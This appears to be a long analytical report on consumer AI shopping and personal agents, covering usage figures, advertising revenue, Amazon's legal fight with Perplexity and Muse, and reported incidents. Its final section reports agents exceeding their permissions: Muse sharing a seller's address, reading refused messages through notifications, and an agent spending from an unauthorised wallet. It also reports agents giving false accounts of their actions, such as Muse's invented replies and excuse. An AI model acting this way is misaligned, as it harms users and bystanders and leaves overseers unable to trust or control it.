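Meta also promoted Muse heavily. Sensor Tower estimates that Muse accounted for 23% of the company's advertising spending in September and 39% in October up to the time of the estimate. About 30% of American users were still using the app seven days after installing it. A large launch campaign brings in many curious people, so the number who stay once Meta advertises Muse less will be a better test of its appeal.

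None of these counts measures usefulness. Tasks completed per active user would come closer, provided that "completed" meant the user got what they asked for. If 3 million people used an agent in a week and it completed 6 million tasks, that would be an average of two per user. If it completed only 600,000, it would have done nothing for most of them. Meta could presumably estimate this from its logs, but no such figure for Muse or Dots seems to be public.

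Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on the call that shopping was the most common use of Muse, and that Meta had to ask Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week. In Comet's logs, shopping made up only a tenth of requests. The products differ, since Muse launched as a consumer app with a built-in payment service, and Comet's logs were a year older. Meta may also be counting something other than requests, such as the share of people who have ever shopped with Muse.

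The size of the purchases is uncertain too. Osmonbekov reports an average of over $200, but *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the same call, gives that average only for the top quarter or so of engaged users who bought something. Even an average over all purchases could mislead, because nine purchases of $30 and one flight for $1,750 average $202. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them make a sale, so these figures matter a great deal to its investors, but they don't show whether the buyers got a good deal.

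### Hours and dollars saved

Accounts of what personal agents do for people are mostly anecdotes. *Instinct invite* (Neely, 2026) describes an agent that sends a news summary each morning, manages the inbox, makes bookings and warns of problems on the commute. Neely, a consultant in Sydney, calls it the first of many such assistants to become part of daily life. The post gives no figure for time saved. It ends with an invitation link, though Neely reports no connection with the company. Bhatia (2026), in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, used the same product for email, flights and daily tasks and found it extremely useful. Both are enthusiasts who try new technology as part of their work. The $300 refund on a television is OpenAI's illustration, not a recorded saving.

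To measure the benefit, a researcher would need to know

time saved = time to do the task by hand − time to instruct the agent − time to check its work − (chance of a mistake × time to put it right)

Suppose an insurance form takes 40 minutes by hand. With an agent, the user spends 3 minutes giving instructions and 7 checking the form, and there is a 20% chance of a mistake that takes 30 minutes to fix. The agent then saves 24 minutes on average. Now suppose a restaurant booking takes 4 minutes by hand. If instructing the agent takes 1 minute, checking the booking takes 2, and there is a 20% chance of a mistake that takes 10 minutes to fix, using the agent takes a minute longer on average. Yang and colleagues similarly suggest that tasks people can easily do themselves may not be worth delegating.

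Logs contain only part of this sum. A provider knows when the user typed the instruction and how long the agent ran, but not how long the user would have taken alone or how much checking they did elsewhere. Financial gains are also hard to measure, because a refund is a gain from the agent only if the user would not have claimed it anyway. The usual solution is a trial that gives an agent to a random half of the participants and compares the two halves. Muse, Dots and Instinct appear to have no published trials of this kind. Yang and colleagues say they still hope to measure the economic value of agents to their users.

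Among these log studies, the data on Anthropic's own staff come closest to measuring an effect. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is good evidence that the agent needed less help, but Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, there was no comparison group, and the users worked for the company that makes the agent. The data also don't show how many hours these users saved.

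### Distrust, and what people connect anyway

Research on how people feel about delegating consists largely of small studies. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) had 31 people try typical tasks with the agents Operator and Manus. Participants were generally impressed but ran into serious difficulties. The agents' abilities often didn't match what people expected, and the agents couldn't recognize their own limits well enough to work well with a person.

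In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 university students used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks and rated the result, their trust and their wish for control after each. The study was designed to separate annoyance at poor work from annoyance at actions the student had not authorised, which an ordinary satisfaction score would combine. The students knew AI well but were mostly new to delegating, and only 64 people answered the screening survey, so the results can't be generalised to the public. Users also could not inspect the agent's plan in advance, set permissions for each action or review a clear record afterwards, so someone who disliked the experience might be happy with the same agent under better controls.

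The wording of a question limits what the answers can establish. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) asks people to recall a task they gave an agent and say whether anything went wrong or did not work as they expected. This is a sensible way to collect examples of failure, but the answers would overstate how often failures occur, because people tend to remember them best. Android Authority attached a poll to Bhatia's article that asked "What's the scariest thing about AI agents?" and offered answers such as access to private data and acting without approval. Such a poll can rank people's fears, but it can't show how many people are afraid, because everyone who answers has to name a fear.

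Bhatia was excited by the agent and kept using it for a month, despite feeling uncomfortable and worrying about privacy. Many Muse users may have similar doubts. According to Сизов, Zuckerberg named connecting email and calendars as another popular use and took it as a sign that people trust Muse's security. That interpretation is too generous, because people who want an agent to sort their mail have to give it access whether they trust Meta or not.

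Widespread distrust is also compatible with rapid adoption because the users are a small share of adults. The United States and Canada have roughly 300 million adults, so 10 million Muse users are about 3% of them. If nine in ten adults refused to let an agent read their mail, 30 million might still agree. Distrust and adoption would contradict each other only if the same people said they would never connect an account and then connected one. To find such cases, researchers would have to match each person's survey answers with their usage records.

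The published adoption figures also don't show how many people have changed their minds and withdrawn access. Someone who stops opening Muse after a week lowers the retention rate, but their mailbox stays connected until they remove the connection or delete the account. Some of those who lost interest in the first week may therefore still have an agent that can read their mail, with nobody checking what it does.

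## Market and court records: what has happened to advertising so far

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Amazon all reported more advertising revenue in July to September 2026, the latest quarter available, than a year earlier. If personal agents were already doing much of people's shopping, that revenue should be falling, or at least growing more slowly.

### Advertising revenue in the third quarter of 2026

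The figure for Google's search business comes from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and the YouTube figure comes from Huamani's *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). Meta's figure comes from EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings to a Deficit* (2026), and Amazon's comes from Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026).

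| Business | Revenue, July to September 2026 | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search and other | $63.35 billion | 12% |
| YouTube advertising | $11.2 billion | 9% |
| Meta advertising | $63.06 billion | 26% |
| Amazon advertising | $19.64 billion | 11% |

Google also places ads on other companies' sites and apps, a business that brought in $7.3 billion in the second quarter, according to PPC Land (2026). If it brought in about the same amount in the third quarter, Google's total advertising revenue for that quarter was roughly $82 billion, about 10% more than a year earlier.

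These accounts are a poor test of how personal agents affect advertising, because the products are new. Muse was available for only the last 23 days of the quarter, and Dots, which could not yet pay for anything, for only the last two days. The agents also have few users compared with the businesses they might disrupt. Google said in 2025 that it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 14 billion a day. If Muse replaced three searches a day for each of its 10 million users, Google would lose about 0.2% of its searches. The share of revenue lost could be larger, because people delegate shopping and travel more readily than idle questions and advertisers pay most for shopping and travel searches, but the loss would still be hard to detect in a quarterly report.

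Growth in Amazon's advertising revenue, which came to a little over $68 billion in 2025, fell from 26% in the second quarter to 11% in the third. This would look like the best evidence of disruption if the date of Prime Day, Amazon's big annual sale, had not changed. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%*, reports that Amazon blames the slowdown mainly on the sale's move into the second quarter in most large countries. Sellers advertise heavily around the sale, so the move raised growth in the second quarter and lowered it in the third.

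Adding the two quarters together removes most of this effect. Amazon sold $39.4 billion of advertising from April to September 2026, up from $33.4 billion in the same months of 2025. Excluding currency effects, sales grew by about 19%, compared with 22% in each of the previous four quarters. Amazon expects growth in the high teens for the rest of the year. This is a mild slowdown, and Amazon's advertising business is now so large that it could hardly keep growing by 22% a year anyway.

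Meta's 26% growth fits the expectation that the feed is the least exposed kind of advertising. Meta showed 10% more ads than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each. EconoTimes reports that Meta partly credited AI that recommends posts and selects ads, without saying how much it contributed. Businesses that followed the advice of Meta's AI assistant for advertisers spent 9% more on ads than similar businesses that didn't use it. Some of those businesses may have been planning to expand anyway, but AI can also help to sell advertising, and Meta's accounts so far contain much more evidence of that than of agents taking viewers away.

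### Why Google's search revenue slowed

Google's search revenue grew 17% in the second quarter, according to *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), and 12% in the third. In the third quarter, people clicked on ads 8% more often than a year earlier, and advertisers paid 4% more per click on average, according to Alphabet's filing, as reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Together these give growth of 12% (1.08 × 1.04 = 1.12). Click growth had slowed, since clicks rose 11% over the first nine months of the year, while their price rose by the same 4%. The click count includes ads in Gmail, Google Maps and Google's app shop, so it isn't a pure measure of search.

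Meanwhile, the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. Southern (2026), in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*, reports that Google partly attributed the slowdown in search revenue growth to lower earnings from AI Mode, a version of its search engine that answers in conversation.

The number of searches and the revenue from them can diverge in this way for two reasons, one more worrying for Google than the other. Suppose an ordinary search earns Google 2 cents and an AI Mode search earns it 1 cent. Last year people made 90 ordinary searches and 10 in AI Mode, and this year they make 20% more searches in total.

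| Case | Ordinary searches | AI Mode searches | Revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 90 | 10 | $1.90 | |
| This year, both grow equally | 108 | 12 | $2.28 | 20% |
| This year, all growth is in AI Mode | 90 | 30 | $2.10 | 11% |
| This year, AI Mode also replaces ordinary searches | 80 | 40 | $2.00 | 5% |

If AI Mode only adds searches, Google earns less per search on average but loses no revenue. If it also replaces ordinary searches, it takes revenue from the older product. Investors worry about the second case. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors told the Associated Press that the market feared "AI cannibalizing the franchise", as Huamani reports. Google's published growth rates don't separate the two cases.

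Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn't Follow*, argues that all but one of Google's reasons for the slowdown are temporary, and that AI Mode's use is growing faster than its revenue. This may be too pessimistic, because new formats often earn little at first. Meta's short videos did so for a couple of years before their ad revenue caught up. But a written answer may have less room for ads than a page of links, and may give people less reason to click.

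Rijo (2026) reports in *Is AI Mode doomed?* that Alphabet lost $482 billion of its market value in the sell-off that followed. Google would have earned about $2.8 billion more in the quarter if search revenue had kept growing at 17%, so investors were reacting to more than one quarter's shortfall. They also had other bad news, including revenue below analysts' forecasts and a warning of much higher spending in 2027. Rijo also discusses a single post on X from a user whose AI Mode button had disappeared, but this is very weak evidence that Google was retreating from AI Mode, especially as it was still expanding the ads there.

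The evidence above concerns AI that answers questions. A person who uses AI Mode reads the answer, may see an ad beside it, and decides what to buy. When an agent does the buying, the person doesn't see that page. The slowdown at Google therefore isn't evidence that agents are undercutting advertising, although it suggests that even a modest change in how people search can affect a very large advertising business.

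### Publishers and the visits they lose

AI answers have hurt publishers more clearly. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. About 18% of searches produced a summary. If the summaries caused the whole difference, publishers as a group lost about 8% of their clicks from Google (0.18 × 7 ÷ 15). This estimate is uncertain because summaries appeared mostly for questions, and people may be less likely to click on a result after asking a question anyway.

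Later figures were much worse. In January 2026 the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism reported, using data from the analytics company Chartbeat, that Google search traffic to news sites had fallen by about a third in a year. Some of that drop probably has other causes, such as changes to Google's ranking and people getting news from video apps.

In the third quarter of 2026, Google showed 14% fewer ads on other companies' sites and apps than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each, Rijo reports. Revenue from these ads therefore fell by only about 2% (0.86 × 1.14 = 0.98). That total combines apps and websites, and higher prices in apps do not help a newspaper that has lost readers. AdMob, which places ads in mobile apps, grew, while AdSense, which mostly serves websites, shrank.

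Publishers may gain little even if agents bring them more traffic, because no person sees the ads when an agent visits. Publishers that rely on advertising will find visit counts less informative unless they count people and software separately.

Retailers have had the opposite experience. Adobe measured a 693.4% rise in visits to American retail sites from generative AI tools during the 2025 holiday season, compared with the year before. Guo and colleagues, who cite the figure, note that the rise started from a modest base. Visits from these tools grew almost eightfold, so a shop that had received 1 in every 1,000 visits from them would now receive about 8 in every 1,000, assuming its total traffic stayed the same.

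The figure also predates Muse and Dots by almost a year. It counts visits from AI tools, and most of those visits were probably people following links in a chatbot's answer. These shoppers still see the retailer's pages, including any sponsored placements. As the share of such visits grows, search engines lose clicks they used to charge for, but the retailer's own advertising revenue stays largely intact. An agent that completes the purchase threatens both the search engine's advertising revenue and the retailer's.

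### How the agents earn money

Muse has a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, and Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them make a sale. EconoTimes reports that Meta named subscriptions and fees as possible sources of revenue but did not say how much Muse had earned. Meta's total non-advertising revenue, including sales of headsets and smart glasses, was $1.54 billion in the third quarter.

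By a rough calculation, Muse is far from replacing Meta's advertising revenue. If 2.5 million people, about the number who use Muse daily, each made one $200 purchase a month through it and merchants paid a 3% fee, Meta would collect $15 million a month. That is $45 million a quarter, or 0.07% of its advertising revenue. Subscriptions could bring in more, but to earn 1% of its advertising revenue from them, Meta would need about 10.5 million people paying $20 a month, roughly as many as have set up Muse at all.

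For now, Meta has much more to lose from damage to its advertising than it can gain from Muse. It still has good reason to build an agent, because if people shopped through a rival's agent, Meta would lose some of the information it uses to show that its ads lead to sales.

Besides keeping ads out of Muse, Meta promises to keep people's conversations with the agent away from its advertising systems. Constantin points out that until Meta releases a version whose contents it can't see, this promise is a policy that Meta could break or change without rebuilding anything. The promise also seems narrower than many users might assume. It covers what people tell Muse, but a shop that sells to a Muse user still knows what it sold and to whom, and many shops report their sales to Meta to measure their ads. Someone who asks Muse to buy a pram could start seeing ads for baby clothes on Instagram even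 if Meta kept its promise.

OpenAI charges for Dots through ChatGPT subscriptions, but it also sells advertising. When it announced ads for ChatGPT in January 2026, it said it would test them in the United States on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, and that they would not influence the answers. Under that plan, the customers who see ads are not the ones who have a dot. This creates less of a conflict of interest than Meta's arrangement, because advertisers don't fund a subscriber's dot. But OpenAI has also charged merchants. When it let people buy from shops inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that merchants would pay a small fee on each sale, and that the fee would not affect which products ChatGPT showed.

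Instinct sends its users shopping suggestions they haven't asked for. A suggestion to buy coffee is ordinary advice if the agent has noticed that the user is running out, but it is very close to an advertisement if a coffee company pays when the user accepts. The user can't tell which it is from the text, and people expect messages in that conversation to come from someone working for them.

Azeem Azhar, who writes the technology newsletter *Exponential View*, has objected that a butler paid by Expedia has divided loyalty. Meta's promises at the launch of Muse don't resolve this objection, because an agent could show no ads, keep every conversation private and still book the hotel that pays its provider the larger fee, as in the ranking rule described earlier. To answer Azhar properly, Meta would have to disclose which merchants pay, how much, and whether the system that ranks the hotels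 has any information about the fees. Until Meta starts charging and gives these details, Azhar's point is a warning about an incentive, and there is no evidence yet that Muse has acted on it.

Travel agents and insurance brokers have also long taken commission, and customers still find them useful. But those customers can usually see several offers and ask a second broker, while a Muse user who delegates the booking may see only one hotel. The experiments with sponsored flights and e-books also give reason to doubt that users would notice if a fee had influenced the choice.

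### Why Amazon blocked Muse

Merchants can also refuse to serve agents. Amazon asked Meta to remove its shop from Muse, but Meta declined. On 20 September 2026, twelve days after Muse's launch, Amazon began blocking it from its American shop. People who sent Muse there saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaking the conditions they had accepted as customers. Bishop (2026) first reported the block in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

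*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) lists Amazon's reasons for blocking Muse. Amazon complains that Meta never told it Muse would use the shop, that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. Amazon also accuses Muse of scraping data from people's accounts, and says that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages and so show people products without taking their shopping history into account.

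The complaint about identification is reasonable, because a shop needs to distinguish a customer's agent from a thief with a stolen password. But an agent that identifies itself is also easier to block, so Meta has little reason to make Muse do so unless Amazon promises to allow it access.

Meta and Amazon may both be telling the truth about login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords, while Amazon objects to another company storing Amazon customers' passwords at all. Even if Muse can't see them, a breach of Meta's storage would still be a problem for Amazon.

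The objection about personalisation is much weaker. An agent with access to someone's mail may have more information about that person's needs than Amazon does, and a user who preferred Amazon's recommendations could open its site. Amazon also sells many of its sponsored placements on the personalised pages.

Bishop reads the block commercially, as part of a wider fight over who controls the shopping experience and the relationship with the customer. Advertising made up about one-eighth of Amazon's third-quarter sales outside cloud computing, and it matters even more to profit. Amazon's operating income was $28.1 billion (Rijo), of which $17.77 billion came from cloud computing (Xinhua), leaving $10.3 billion for everything else. Its advertising revenue was $19.64 billion. Since ads cost relatively little to deliver once the shop exists, Amazon's businesses outside cloud computing might well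 have lost money without them.

When Muse buys a kettle on Amazon, Amazon may lose only the ad revenue from the sponsored kettle at the top of the page. If people get used to starting their shopping with Muse, Amazon could also lose their next purchase to a cheaper shop that Muse finds.

Amazon runs its own agents, including Buy for Me, which buys from other companies' sites on a customer's behalf. According to Guo and colleagues, the related Shop Direct programme lists more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants, and tens of millions of these are eligible for Buy for Me. Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, argued that applications that buy from other businesses should act openly and respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part. She compared such applications to food delivery apps and online travel agencies.

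It is a fair principle, but Amazon's own record is mixed. In January 2026 some small shops complained that Amazon had listed their products through these programmes without asking, and Amazon replied that they could opt out. Meta's refusal to let Amazon opt out of Muse is worse, but a rule that merchants must consent first would also have restrained Amazon.

Amazon could be refusing for both security and commercial reasons. If Muse identified itself and used a login method that didn't give Meta the password, and Amazon still refused, the commercial explanation would look much stronger.

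### Merchants that let agents in

Other merchants have chosen to cooperate. Walmart announced in October 2025 that people would be able to buy its products through ChatGPT. Google has announced the Universal Commerce Protocol, shared rules for how AI products, merchants and payment companies exchange information during a purchase. Constantin reports that Meta has promised that Muse will support Shop Pay, the checkout service of Shopify, whose software runs many independent online shops.

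A small shop has less to lose from shopping agents than Amazon does. It probably sells no advertising on its own site and pays Google or Meta to bring in customers, so an agent that arrives ready to buy could save it money. Walmart faces a harder choice. Agents could threaten its growing advertising business, but it also competes with Amazon and could gain shoppers whose agents can't buy there.

Cooperation also gives a merchant some control. Through an official connection, the merchant can decide what product information the agent gets, recognise the agent, and confirm that the customer approved the order. An agent that uses the ordinary website takes whatever information it finds there. The risk is that the agent's provider will raise its fee once enough customers arrive through the agent. Hotels have had this experience with online travel agencies, which bring them guests and charge a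 substantial commission.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's legal dispute over shopping agents began with Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser. The dispute became public in November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | A federal district court grants Amazon a preliminary injunction that bars Comet's assistant from Amazon accounts |
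| 11 June | The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit hears arguments in Seattle |
| 4 August | A panel of three judges removes the injunction and sends the case back to the district court |
| 10 September | The Ninth Circuit refuses Amazon's request to reconsider |
| 21 September | Amazon files an amended complaint against Perplexity |

A preliminary injunction is a temporary order that applies while a case continues. To get one, Amazon had to show, among other things, that it was likely to win. It relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American law against hacking. Amazon needed to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond its authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The district court was satisfied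 on the loss, but Amazon failed in the Ninth Circuit because the judges did not accept that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers.

Their reasoning depends on how Comet works. Suppose a user asks its assistant to find dish soap on Amazon.

1. The browser, on the user's own computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
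3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
4. The browser clicks the button, which sends Amazon another request from the user's computer.

Several organisations, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Mozilla, told the court that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges followed the Supreme Court's decision in Van Buren v. United States and took "access" to mean entering a computer system or part of one. They held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not by itself count as entering Amazon's servers.

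The law applies to persons, so the court had to decide who had gained access. It treated the assistant as a tool and decided that the user had gained access with its help. Amazon's claim under a similar Californian law also failed. That law may define access more broadly, and it covers a person who causes unauthorised access, but the judges decided that the two claims must have the same outcome.

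Perplexity compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does far more than a browser that displays pages, and that Perplexity itself had likened the assistant to an efficient human shopper. The judges did not decide which comparison was better. Amazon's description has some merit, since the assistant makes choices that autofill does not, but those choices don't determine who entered the computer, which is the question under the statute.

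The court also considered the public interest. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon soon asked the court to reconsider. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September.

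### What the courts have not decided

The ruling removed a temporary order, so Amazon could still win the case with better evidence. According to Constantin, Amazon's amended complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. The accusation is unproven, but the ruling rests on a particular description of what the servers do. If Amazon could show that they contacted its shop directly, much of the reasoning would no longer apply to Comet.

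The court also left Amazon free to set rules in its terms of service, and Constantin notes that both the amended complaint and the block on Muse rely on contract law. But those terms bind Amazon's customers, and shops rarely want to sue their customers. To win against an agent's provider, Amazon would probably have to show that the provider had accepted the terms itself or had wrongly led customers to break them.

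The largest gap concerns agents that run in the cloud. Comet runs on the user's computer, but Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's data centre, so Meta's own computer sends the requests to Amazon. Meta could argue that the user is still accessing the shop, just as someone who rents a computer remains responsible for what they do with it. Amazon could cite an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, Facebook v. Power Ventures. Power gathered people's social media accounts in one place. It had its users' permission, but it kept connecting to Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, and the court held it liable. Amazon relied on that case against Perplexity, and the judges found that it didn't fit neatly. It may fit Muse better, because Power, like Meta, connected from its own computers.

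If courts accepted that difference, two agents that buy the same soap for the same person could have different legal positions because one runs on a laptop and the other in a data centre. Providers would then have a reason to move part of the work back to the user's device. That would be a problem for agents whose main attraction is that they keep working while the laptop is shut.

The Ninth Circuit did not order Amazon to serve anyone's agent, so Amazon can still try to detect agents and turn them away, as it did with Muse six weeks after losing the appeal. A provider can respond by making its agent look more like a human shopper, but this gives Amazon more reason to complain about hidden agents, and the user's task may still fail halfway through.

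## Reported incidents and who answers for them

Most evidence on harm from personal agents in ordinary use comes from individual accounts by users, employees and journalists. The best documented case involves a second-hand keyboard in Toronto and raises most of the legal questions about who answers for an agent's acts.

### The keyboard sale

Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology online, listed the keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in September 2026 and asked Muse to deal with the buyers. He said in an interview for Sataua's *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (2026) that it was an experiment. According to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, he meant to hand over his listings for one day.

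The Guardian spoke to Robb and the buyer, whom it calls Usman. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarises what they said. On 24 September Robb entered his address as the pickup location and separately approved automatic replies. That Saturday Usman asked whether the keyboard was still available and got an immediate yes. Muse agreed a price with him and sent him Robb's address. Robb says Muse accepted lowball offers.

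Usman arrived several hours later with his wife and daughter. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users* reports that the drive took about half an hour. He texted that he was outside and got the reply "yep I'm here!" Nobody came out, and after 20 minutes he gave up. An hour later he received an apology from Robb's account saying Robb had "got tied up". Muse had invented both messages. Robb didn't know Usman existed, and first wrote to him a day later. The two men eventually made amends.

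Robb says he never allowed Muse to give buyers his address and expected to approve each offer. By his account of a conversation with Meta, when he asked Muse to handle his Marketplace messages, it showed him two choices, "Allow One Time" and "Allow Always", and he picked the second. That let Muse answer every later message with any information he had supplied, including his address. He says Meta promised to make this clearer.

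Before that conversation, David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, had replied to Robb publicly. Singleton said that in similar reports Meta had consistently found that Muse was following direct instructions and asking for permission correctly. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, rightly pointed out that neither Singleton's statement nor Robb's screenshots established what had happened.

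The two accounts are compatible, because a setting may have permitted the replies even though Robb never agreed to a stranger coming to his door. Some buyer eventually has to get the pickup address, so the disagreement is about who decides when, and an "Allow Always" button is a poor way to settle that. Meta's executives had told Axios at the launch that users could limit a permission to one task, transaction or period. Sentinel, Muse's gatekeeper, prompts the user only if it finds no policy that covers an action, so Robb's choice probably turned off the prompt he was waiting for.

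Muse told Robb that it had wrongly treated the pickup address and the approved replies as permission to send the address out. "I never asked for consent," it wrote. This is weaker evidence than an employee's admission would be, because a language model asked about a mistake produces a plausible explanation that may not be the actual cause. The explanation does, however, fit Meta's version.

Robb then told Muse to stop giving out his address and asked friends to test it. He says it gave the address to five people. The button is a weaker explanation for this. Perhaps the instruction he typed into the chat didn't cancel the standing permission. If so, an old setting overrode his latest instruction, when the latest instruction should take priority. Only Robb has described this test, and the friends were presumably trying to get the address.

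Robb had also assumed that Muse's messages would be labeled as AI-written, since Meta owns Muse, Marketplace and Messenger. They weren't, and Usman thought throughout that he was talking to Robb. With a label, he could at least have asked to hear from Robb directly before putting his family in the car.

### Private messages and a stranger's bank balance

A few days earlier, Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc. magazine, had been texting a podcast co-host about new iPhones. Muse sent Aten a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column, and pointed out a message from an editor about Monday's deadline. Aten remembered explicitly refusing Muse access to those messages. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* adds that when Aten asked Muse what it had done, it gave a false account.

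Until November, the evidence for this was one person's recollection of a settings screen. Reuters then reported on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees about unwanted behaviour by Muse. Muse had reminded one employee to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. A colleague replied that Muse's permission to read push notifications was on by default on Android phones.

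Encryption doesn't prevent an AI agent from reading private messages. It protects a message on its way between two phones, but the receiving phone has to decrypt the message to display it, and any program that can read the notification can then read the text. Working with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit, Reuters got Muse to read Signal messages through the notifications on an Android phone. On an Apple laptop, Muse used the screenshot and accessibility tools, which exist partly to help people with disabilities. In both cases, Muse bypassed the Connector tool, where users are supposed to choose which apps it can connect to.

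The testers asked Muse to read the messages, so their results show what it could access but not how often it reads messages without being asked. The results still make Aten's story considerably more credible. Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, said Muse can use other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant, which is hard to reconcile with a default setting. Apple changed its operating system that week to give users more control over what agents can read.

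In other posts, employees described product orders they hadn't placed, a childcare request they hadn't made and chats apparently meant for somebody else. Muse told one employee, who used it for fishing weather and tides, that his Capital One balance was $2,722.58 and his Charles Schwab balance was $5,899.57. He had never discussed banking with it and feared the figures belonged to another user.

If the amounts came from other users' accounts, Muse leaked data between accounts, which Meta's separate virtual machines should make impossible. If Muse made the amounts up, nobody's privacy was breached, but its users can't trust what it tells them about money. The amounts were exact to the cent, but that doesn't show they were real, since a language model can invent exact figures too. Roberts called the cases isolated, and said that many of the apparent mix-ups were inventions and that Meta had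 already dealt with them. Reuters couldn't establish which explanation was right, though Meta could probably find out from its logs.

Meta also told TechCrunch that employees use different versions of Muse from the public, according to Сизов's *Meta Muse плутає розмови та може розголошувати особисті дані* (2026). The public version may therefore not mix up accounts. But the difference in versions doesn't explain the Signal problem, which Reuters reproduced with outside testers. Staff had already reported before the launch that Muse got around its guardrails and exposed users' photos, according to TechCentral's *Meta’s new AI agent can spend your money on your behalf* (2026).

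### Three hundred emails and other cases

The clearest reported case involving Dots is an office move that a co-founder of the AI start-up Plato described to Business Insider. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенту OpenAI доручили переїзд офісу, а він засипав усіх листами* (2026) retells the story in Ukrainian. The founder gave a dot access to his mail and an insurance contact, and asked it to arrange movers, insurance and whatever the new lease required. The dot asked him questions several times, and each time he told it to manage by itself.

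Within days the dot had sent about 300 emails to movers, insurers and building managers, often three or four in a row to the same person. When someone proposed meeting at 9:00, it wrote separately to check that this meant Pacific time. It told some of the parties needless details about others. One thread grew so long that the new building's administrator had to start another, and the movers complained that they couldn't keep up. The movers still weren't booked, and the founder found new ones without using the dot.

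He seems to have pushed questions onto everybody else by refusing to answer them. If each email took two minutes to read and answer, 300 of them took ten hours of other people's time. OpenAI's documentation describes an automatic review that checks each email's recipient and content before it goes out. An email asking about a time zone would easily pass such a check, but the harm came from the number of emails. OpenAI didn't respond to Business Insider, so the founder's account is the only one.

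In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described on X how an OpenClaw agent started deleting her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. She thought the agent had lost her instruction when it condensed its earlier text to make room for a very large mailbox. Axios says the agent deleted files on her Mac, but her own post is probably the better source.

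In October Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*). In July, during one of the company's own tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two months it took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable".

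OpenAI reported that on 26 June an internal research model updating a cryptocurrency trading app failed to get free test tokens and then spent some from a wallet it had no permission to use. Despite its title, *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) makes clear that the tokens were worth very little. The model was not working as anyone's personal agent, but the incident is still a good small example of an agent treating access to something as permission to use it.

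Sorted by what went wrong, several of the cases appear more than once.

| Failure | Cases | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Authority exceeded | The keyboard sale, Aten's messages, the Signal reminder, Yue's mail, OpenAI's test wallet | Users may have granted more than they realised |
| False report | "Yep I'm here!" and the later excuse, Muse's answer to Aten, invented purchases, the police tip | Nobody outside the companies has the full logs |
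| Leak | Robb's address, details of the office move, perhaps the bank balances | The balances may be fictional |
| Harm to a third party | Usman's wasted trip, the movers and building managers, the Philadelphia police | The losses were small, and Usman is the only private outsider whose own account is public |

### Why the cases don't give a rate

Muse had about 11.2 million accounts in late November, according to 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy*. If each account hands over one task a week, and one task in a million ends as badly as the keyboard sale, there are about 11 such cases a week. At one in a thousand, there are about 11,000. The published stories are compatible with either figure, because most people whose agent embarrasses them don't contact a newspaper.

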